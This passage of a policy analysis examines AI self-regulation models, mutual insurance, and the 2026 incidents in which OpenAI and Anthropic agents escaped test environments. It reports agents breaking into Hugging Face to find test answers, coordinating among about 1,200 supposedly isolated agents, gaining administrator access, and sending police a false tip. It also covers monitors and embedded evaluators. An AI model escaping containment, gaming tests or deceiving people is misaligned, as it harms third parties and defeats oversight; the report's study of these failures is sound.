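An AI industry body might also have too few members for the threat of a permanent ban to be believable. FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms and can ban one without much effect on the market. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence, and banning one permanently would remove a large part of the industry. Thomas argues that a small membership also has an advantage, because a frontier developer is easier to watch than a fraudster among thousands of brokers. Suspending a single model for a few weeks would be a more believable penalty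 than a ban and would still cost a developer a lot of money.

FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is far larger than the Forum's $3 million, but the Forum collects slightly more per member. FINRA's budget comes to a little over $400,000 for each of its 3,000 firms. Checking a frontier model probably takes far more effort than checking an average brokerage, so an AI regulator would need much more money per member than FINRA has.

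Financial self-regulation has had serious failures too. A 1994 scandal over dealers who avoided quoting certain prices led the SEC to require more outsiders on governing boards. Later, Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud while FINRA was supposed to be regulating firms like his. Thomas thinks a new body could learn from these failures, and notes that the SEC has repeatedly judged that the model's advantages outweigh its faults. But the SEC helped build the system, so its judgment is not entirely independent.

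### An insurer that its own customers own

Trout's proposal starts from the familiar problem that the threat of being sued gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe could owe far more than it owned, go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid. Trout also cites the race for market share and the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's shared reputation.

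Insurance can make this worse through moral hazard, and it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for that. The insurer can inspect a developer, base its premium on its risk, require it to follow safety standards, have it bear part of any loss, or pay for safety research that benefits all the insurer's customers.

A mutual has a particular reason to do these things well. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. Each pays a premium equal to its expected cost of $200 million, for a total of $1 billion. Then one becomes careless and doubles its risk. If the mutual does not notice and divides the cost equally, everyone's premium rises to $240 million. The careless developer pays only $40 million of the extra $200 million it caused, and the other four pay the remaining $160 million. As owners of the insurer, those four would want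 it to inspect the careless developer and charge it $400 million.

This gives the members a financial interest in each other's safety, as a shared reputation does, but the premium is far easier to measure than a reputation. It also puts pressure on a single developer without anyone having to prove that the developer broke a rule.

Trout thinks developers would not create such a company by themselves, so he favours a legal requirement to buy insurance against catastrophes, but not against routine losses. The requirement would forbid "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, since a developer could otherwise comply by moving money between its own accounts. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation point out that insurers have sometimes charged too little for a risk to win customers, and have encouraged box-ticking instead of real precautions. Having one specialised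 insurer should prevent a price war, because it would have no rivals to undercut, but would not prevent box-ticking.

Pricing is the hardest part. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the 1% risk in the example, or the 2% risk for a careless developer, and a model released next year may behave differently from this year's. Thomas points out that cybersecurity insurers struggled for years with similar problems. They eventually reduced their customers' losses mainly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates, not by sophisticated judgment of risk. An AI mutual might likewise stop the worst practices even if it couldn't identify the best ones.

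The pooled money may also be too little to cover a disaster. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides further cover above that. The five developers in the example together pay in $1 billion a year, so they would need 20 years to save enough for one $20 billion loss. Members would have to promise to pay more after a disaster, or taxpayers would have to cover the rest.

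### The plan for a Standards Authority

The largest developers have begun to borrow from the FINRA model, but without its legal basis. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were going ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people with knowledge of the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch before the new year or soon after it.

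According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The idea stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. The developers' new authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write incident-reporting rules, and accredit independent auditors. It would also set out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, which the Forum has never done.

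The plan leaves open the questions in the table above. The founders had not decided who could join or on what terms, or whether the authority would test models itself. They did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to these competitors. Someone who had worked with the Forum made the more basic criticism that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation.

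Without a law, the authority could expel a member but could not stop it from releasing models. It would be closer to Responsible Care after 2005, with outside auditors and voluntary membership, than to FINRA. Customers or insurers might give its decisions some force by refusing to deal with developers that fail an audit. If they do not, a developer that finds a rule too expensive can leave, and its rivals will have the same reason Anthropic had to relax their standards.

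### The case for a voluntary body

An industry body without power to punish may still be worth having. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examine aviation and nuclear power, two industries where they consider joint safety bodies to have been key to improving safety. They argue that similar bodies could reduce the risks of AI by using developers' own expertise and money, without overburdening them. They name two candidates, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium around the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Forum joined that consortium in 2024.

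The strongest argument here is probably expertise. The people who know most about how a frontier model fails work for the company that built it, and they can warn other firms long before a legislature defines the problem. A voluntary body can also start work immediately, and the Forum's members were exchanging jailbreaks while the White House was still debating whether to have a regulator.

Punishment can even get in the way of learning. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. Pilots would report less if they expected a fine each time. A developer might also hesitate to tell the Forum about a dangerous flaw if the Forum could then suspend its model. This is a reason to keep the sharing of warnings separate from enforcement,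 perhaps in different organisations, but not a reason to go without enforcement, since the aviation regulator can still take away a pilot's licence.

The comparison is limited mainly because airlines and nuclear operators cooperated under regulators with real power over them, so we cannot tell from their record what cooperation achieves by itself. Simpson and colleagues seem to accept that governments have a part to play, since two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators. Their evidence, which includes incident statistics and case histories, also isolates the effect of a voluntary programme less well than the comparisons of members and non-members in the chemical industry.

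AI developers share one of the nuclear operators' motives. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article in favour of self-regulation, describes the companies as hostages of one another. It notes that public support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Whether AI companies are hostages to the same degree depends on whether the public, customers and investors blame all of them for what one does.

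## The 2026 AI agent incidents: did one developer's failure cost the others trust?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, such as writing and testing a program.) *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models its users download. Hugging Face did not know whose AI model had powered the agents.

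For five days, any maker of a capable model could have been responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the main intrusion to the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

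OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand the extent of the problem. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, but only for the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

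On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in a post titled "Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations". Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the incidents went back to April. By the time Anthropic published its investor prospectus in the autumn, it counted four models that had entered other organisations' systems. In one case, described in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information.

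More disclosures followed. In late September, OpenAI said that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports the company's statement that the models saw only public information there. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) says that other tech companies, which it does not name, had also disclosed agents hacking external websites.

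### Spillover or a common cause

These later disclosures make it hard to tell whether OpenAI's failure hurt its rivals. Trust in Anthropic might have fallen after July through a spillover, with people blaming the whole industry for what OpenAI's agents did. It might also have fallen because of what Anthropic's own agents did. In that case the accidents at both companies would have a common cause, a weakness they share, and neither company would have harmed the other's reputation.

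Several such weaknesses are plausible. Developers have to test how well their models can hack, and they reduce safeguards to do it, so any developer with a leaky test environment could have had an accident like OpenAI's. Developers also use some of the same outside testers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and a security contractor called Irregular as separate from the one at Hugging Face. If a contractor makes the same mistake in tests for two developers, both will have an incident at about the same time.

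Suppose trust in OpenAI falls by 12 points and trust in Anthropic by 8. If Anthropic's own incidents account for 7 of its 8 points, the spillover from OpenAI is at most one point, but if they account for none, it could be as much as 8. Researchers couldn't separate the two effects from these figures alone. It would help to know how much trust fell in a developer that had no incidents. Google and Meta are obvious candidates, but the Associated Press mentioned other companies, so it isn't safe to assume that Google and Meta had none.

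The dates offer another way to separate them. From 21 to 30 July, OpenAI had admitted responsibility but Anthropic had not yet disclosed anything, so a fall in trust in Anthropic during those nine days could not have been a reaction to its own announcement. A daily poll that asked about each company by name would have been useful, as would a daily share price.

Even if trust in Anthropic had clearly fallen in those nine days, that would not have been unfair. Someone who learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped might have guessed, correctly, that Anthropic's had too. Outsiders in Tirole's model reason the same way. But better information about each firm, the usual remedy suggested for a shared reputation, would have made Anthropic look worse.

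OpenAI's accident may also have affected other developers by exposing accidents of their own. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but the public didn't hear of them until nine days after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI's experience could well have led Anthropic to check its old test records, though the timing doesn't prove it. A developer that finds and discloses such incidents loses some trust in the short run, even if its honesty is good for everyone.

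OpenAI had its own reasons for describing the problem as general. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and said that many other companies' models would soon have similar abilities. Union Carbide's chairman said much the same after Bhopal. OpenAI was at least partly right, given what Anthropic later disclosed. But OpenAI's staff missed warnings in May and July, which looks more like a failure of one company's management, and there is no particular reason to assume that every rival would have missed them.

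### The federal investigation came too early

On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An investigation of a whole industry, confirmed ten weeks after one firm admitted to a serious accident, looks like a clear case of spillover.

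The dates count against this. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. She also says it had been under way "for weeks", although a start before that date would make it at least ten weeks old. CBS News, in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, says that the FTC opened it in the summer, and the Associated Press cites a report that it had lasted for months. All three descriptions fit a start in late June or early July.

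If Walker is right, OpenAI's admission cannot have caused the investigation. The FTC probably had wider concerns about AI already. It could have been reacting to Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, but only if it opened the investigation within five days, before anyone outside OpenAI knew which company was at fault.

The incidents may still have changed what the FTC asked and whom it asked first. On 14 October, it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that subpoenas to other organisations would follow. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their own agents, so one would expect the FTC to start with them if it judged companies on their individual records. But they are also the two best-known specialised AI developers, and the FTC might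 have started with them anyway. It would be much better evidence of spillover if the FTC sent a demand to a developer with no incidents and cited what OpenAI's agents had done.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, does distrust the industry as a whole, but for a different reason. Walker reports that Ferguson claims AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. On that view, AI executives' warnings are the reason for distrust, and a developer with a perfect safety record could be just as suspect.

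Most other legal actions have targeted OpenAI. The table combines the FTC's actions with lawsuits reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Walker, Engadget and Moran, 2026).

| Action | Date | Developers named |
|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Florida's request for a temporary injunction | 28 September | OpenAI |
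| Suit by a public interest law group over the Hugging Face breach | 29 September | OpenAI |
| Consumer protection suit by eight state attorneys general | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| First FTC subpoenas | 14 October | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Suit by a coalition of advocacy groups | Reported in November | Anthropic and other developers |

The suit over the Hugging Face breach is the most informative because it clearly responds to that accident and names only the company that caused it. Florida's action is weaker evidence that officials distinguished between the developers. The state had already filed a complaint against OpenAI by June, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, so it would probably have been pursuing OpenAI in September regardless of what happened in July.

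The advocacy groups do treat several developers alike in their suit. But as Moran describes it, they accuse the developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Their complaint is about a kind of product, and they could have made it even without the intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Americans were already turning against AI

In an autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In another poll that autumn, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

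Opinion had been getting worse long before July, though. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University survey from March 2026, in which 55% of Americans said that AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had been 44% in April 2025, so it was rising by about one point a month. If it had gone on rising at that rate, it would have reached about 62% by October without any help from OpenAI's agents. Anyone who repeats the question has to compare the answer with 62%, not 55%. (The ABC figure of 57% can't be used for this, because the two surveys asked different questions.)

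The most relevant finding in the ABC survey is that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which OpenAI's agents had done. Fewer saw a high risk of lost jobs (65%) or human extinction (33%). But without earlier results for the same question, nobody can tell whether the incidents raised the 73% figure, or by how much.

Navigator Research asked Americans the same question about AI in September and in the first days of October. The share who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46%, and the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45% (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026). This net improvement of ten points came just after OpenAI had disclosed its models' contacts with government sites and halted the release of its newest model over safety. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce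 a net change of more than eight or nine points, so the improvement may well be real.

Both of Navigator's surveys came after the July incidents, so they would not show a sudden drop that month, but they do make a steadily growing backlash less plausible. Perhaps most people had barely heard of Hugging Face, or the companies' public candour impressed some of them.

Americans also have other reasons to dislike AI companies. In the ABC survey, about two thirds opposed building new data centres, and a dispute over electricity bills affects every developer that needs a data centre. An industry-wide fall in trust could therefore result as easily from a dispute over electricity as from an incident in one developer's test environment.

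Many surveys cannot show whether one developer's failure reduced trust in the others, because they ask about AI companies as a group. On 13 November, for example, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they rate the leaders of major AI companies in general (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests. A voter who is furious with OpenAI but has no opinion about the other companies might well say the same.

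### Why share prices are little help so far

The best evidence of spillover in the chemical industry came from share prices. Barnett and King's event study is hard to repeat for July 2026, mainly because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares.

Some companies that build frontier models were publicly traded, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, but most of Alphabet's value comes from other businesses. Suppose frontier AI makes up a tenth of Alphabet's value, and an accident at OpenAI cuts that part's value by 1.1%, the average loss that a close rival suffered from a chemical accident in the late 1980s. Alphabet's shares would fall by 0.11%, less than they move on an ordinary day.

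Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Google's stake at more than $100 billion at Anthropic's share offering price. A change in Alphabet's share price after an OpenAI accident would therefore reflect investors' views of Anthropic's models as well as Google's own.

SpaceX, which operates the chatbot Grok, first sold shares to the public in June. Shortly beforehand, Christopher wrote in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* that SpaceX would be worth $1.8 trillion. By mid-July its shares had traded for only a few weeks, too short a time to establish how they normally moved with the market. SpaceX also launches rockets, so its share price, like Alphabet's, reflects more than its AI business.

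Competition also makes a loss of trust harder to detect. An accident at OpenAI might lower the value of Google's AI business by making investors expect stricter rules for every developer, but it might also raise that value by sending some of OpenAI's customers to Google. An event study measures only the net effect. If the two effects cancelled out, Google's share price would not move, and researchers could wrongly conclude that there was no loss of trust.

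The number of accidents matters too. Suppose the five-day abnormal return of a large AI company has a standard deviation of 5%, about half that in the chemical sample. To estimate a loss of 1.1% with a standard error half that size, a researcher would need about 83 independent observations, or 21 accidents with four listed developers. In practice it would take more, because AI shares tend to rise and fall together, so each new observation adds less information. Barnett and King could pool 92 accidents across hundreds of companies.

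Private share sales can't supply the missing evidence. Investors priced OpenAI at $852 billion in March and did not have to price it again in July. Some private shares change hands between funding rounds, and The Paypers cites a 123% rise in Anthropic's value on these markets in early 2026, compared with about 11% for OpenAI. Anthropic's value was already rising faster before the incidents, so a wider difference in August would not have shown that investors were punishing OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident.

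### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI had still not listed. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and later fell to about $99.

By then, investors knew about OpenAI's intrusion and Anthropic's own incidents, and Anthropic's prospectus included 93 pages of risks. They still paid more than the company originally asked, so it is hard to argue that the events of July made a frontier developer unattractive to own.

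But the price could have been higher without the incidents, and that price can't be observed. The Tech Portal calculates that $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may issue later, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. That is a fall of a quarter, but AI companies in general had lost favour during those weeks, which The Korea Times attributes to worries about debt and the cost of infrastructure.

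The listing should make future accidents easier to study. By about late November 2027, Anthropic's shares would have 254 trading days of prices, as many as Barnett and King had, and a researcher could estimate how the shares react to an accident. A shorter history would allow an earlier estimate. The Hugging Face disclosures suggest a design for such a study, because investors learned of the attack on one date and of the culprit on another. Rivals' shares might fall on the first date because investors think all agents are more dangerous, or because each rival is a suspect. If the shares recovered when the culprit came forward, suspicion probably caused most of the fall.

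### Customers kept buying

Anthropic's sales give some idea of how customers reacted, though Anthropic had accidents of its own. The Tech Portal reports that the company's revenue was $16.96 billion for July to September, 47% more than in the previous three months. Any trust customers lost in Anthropic, whether because of OpenAI's accident or its own, did not stop them from buying much more.

The same figures imply that revenue rose by more than 140% between the first and second quarters, from about $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion, so growth of 47% is a large slowdown. That could reflect some loss of trust, but some slowdown was inevitable because no company can grow by 140% a quarter for long. Anthropic might also have won business from OpenAI after July, which would have hidden a loss of trust in agents generally. Monthly sales for several developers, including one without incidents, would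 be much more informative.

Corporate security specialists seem to have treated the attack as a lesson about agents in general. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (27 July 2026) was written for security chiefs at companies that run AI agents from any developer. Advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said that OpenAI's account left open what standards the industry should adopt. If such advice led a bank to postpone using Google's agents because OpenAI's had escaped, that would be a spillover. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust among the ways a safety failure could affect investors, but these are forecasts rather than evidence of lost sales.

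Hugging Face itself took some work away from the commercial developers, though for a different reason. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A developer that responded to the incident by tightening those safeguards might lose more customers who investigate attacks.

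There is much less public evidence of how insurers have reacted to these incidents than there was after Bhopal, when a broker said within three months that underwriters were refusing to cover even harmless chemical operations. A comparable sign today would be a new exclusion for damage by AI agents in every developer's policies. If insurers instead raised only OpenAI's premiums, they would be distinguishing between the firms.

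### Warnings from inside the companies

Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models had caused no harm. Dow's vice president said almost exactly the same thing about chemicals after Bhopal.

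The warning is evidence of what Anthropic fears, but it doesn't show that the fear has come true. Companies that sell shares have to disclose risks, and their lawyers prefer to list too many because investors may sue over one that was left out. Anthropic could have written the same sentence even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

AI company executives and employees also called for the government to intervene in the development of frontier models, according to Engadget. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* was part of this debate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Moran quotes his view that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

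These appeals are hard to use as evidence of spillover, because employees know things that outsiders do not. An engineer who has watched her own company's models misbehave may want every developer to slow down, even if she had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face. Her signature is better evidence of a common cause than of spillover. It also fits the assurance problem that Gunningham described in chemicals, since she may think her employer will slow down only if its rivals do. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on supervising advanced models, gave commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

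### Signs that outsiders tell developers apart

The public distinguishes between AI developers. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters from early May, ten weeks before the intrusion. Net favorability, the share of voters with a positive view minus the share with a negative one, averaged +20 points for Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. It ranged from −20 to −42 for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Executives' ratings also differed, with Amodei at −33 and OpenAI's Sam Altman at −51.

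These differences probably have little to do with safety, because people like Google for its search engine and Microsoft for its office software. When the pollsters asked which company voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with only 10%. Voters could tell the brands apart, but most had no favourite on responsible AI development, the one quality that matters for a shared safety reputation.

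Anthropic has tried to distinguish itself from other developers. City AM reports that the company claims to have the strongest safeguards, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it warns in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar measures. Customers can't easily check Anthropic's claim, and the company's own incidents make it harder to accept on trust.

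The May survey could still become the best test of spillover in public opinion, because it scored each company separately shortly before the incidents. The pollsters would need to repeat the same questions and compare the change in each developer's score with its part in the incidents. If scores fell for OpenAI and Anthropic but held steady for Google and Microsoft, voters would seem to be blaming the firms whose agents broke into other people's systems. A similar fall for a developer with no known incident would point towards spillover, especially if opinion of Apple, a technology company that is not a leading developer of frontier models, had not changed.

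## Outside evaluators and auditors that AI developers accept voluntarily

Anthropic's customers can't easily check its claim to have the strongest safeguards, but an outside evaluator with enough access might be able to. Until recently, evaluators often saw a model only once it was finished, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. An evaluator who has only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff run it. And models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

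Apollo, a research group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had an interest in reaching this conclusion because it was hoping to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument is still good, because the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face arose well before there was a finished model for outsiders to test.

### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI let outsiders examine that attack within weeks, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August. By METR's count, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

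On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

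Between these announcements, on 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, a board committee and an outside check. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC article, quotes the clause on outside checks, under which companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor checks a company against a standard, while an evaluator may only test what a model can do. Because either is enough, a company could arguably keep this promise without anyone examining how it makes decisions.

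No court can enforce the accord. Its main advantage is breadth, since it includes xAI, which has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. Having the outside evaluator or auditor report to a board committee could also be useful, because directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance later.

By early December there were more agreements than results, so we can judge the terms of these arrangements much better than their effects. METR had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will last four months. Apollo did not give a start date, but the pilot will run until at least the middle of March 2027.

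### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and the accord's wording seems to let each company do so. The choices look reasonable so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticizes OpenAI's terms but considers its partners credible. As with the chemical auditors, though, a developer can replace an evaluator it finds too strict, and losing access would hurt even a nonprofit that charges nothing.

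Payment adds to the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this evaluation work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

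Suppose Accenture's evaluators find a serious flaw a week before Anthropic plans to release a model. If Accenture published a critical report, it could lose the evaluation work and damage a larger business relationship. It might publish anyway, because covering up for a client would risk its reputation, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains a similar principle, that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to meet this principle.

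Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, differs from the other evaluators in that it will work mainly to help its client's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. This could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles contract engineering more than oversight. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

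Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but the nonprofits would need funders and would have to hire people whom developers could pay far more.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's employees can talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions: customer data, confidential legal advice, and details of how the company designs its models.

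Apollo's six researchers will have less access at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can study code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. They can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive.

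Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees help an outsider find blind spots. OpenAI gave almost the same reason for admitting outsiders a year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

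The warning signs that OpenAI missed in May and July show why an outside evaluator's access matters. An evaluator who could read messages from both groups that saw the signs might have connected them. If the evaluator could speak only to approved employees, OpenAI would have had to approve the right ones, and it did not know then who they were.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, Formosa Deportiva reports. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking.

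A narrow scope can limit an evaluator as much as restricted access. METR and Redwood investigated only one week in July, so they could not determine whether managers should have acted in May. In its new assignment at OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward), so the assignment would not cover dangerous behavior that appeared in a smaller run.

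Even full access is of limited use to a small team. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would receive as many documents as an employee does and would also have to design their own tests. He is probably right if an audit has to cover the whole company, but six people could examine one model or one set of monitors thoroughly.

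### What they can publish

The table compares the terms for four assessments, drawn from NDTV, Infobae, Mowshowitz and CNA. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in July and August 2026 that was separate from the Hugging Face investigation.

| Evaluator | Terms of publication |
|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication |
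| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact information in narrow, predefined categories; METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | A broad summary only; OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

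How much a reader can trust a report depends on whether the evaluator may discuss the company's redactions. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's monitors work well, and the company has removed a page about the cases where they failed. If the evaluator can't mention the missing page, the report will mislead the public even though the evaluator was honest. METR avoided this problem in an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

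In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report, while the public got only the summary, more than two months after the work ended. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's terms do allow more transparency.

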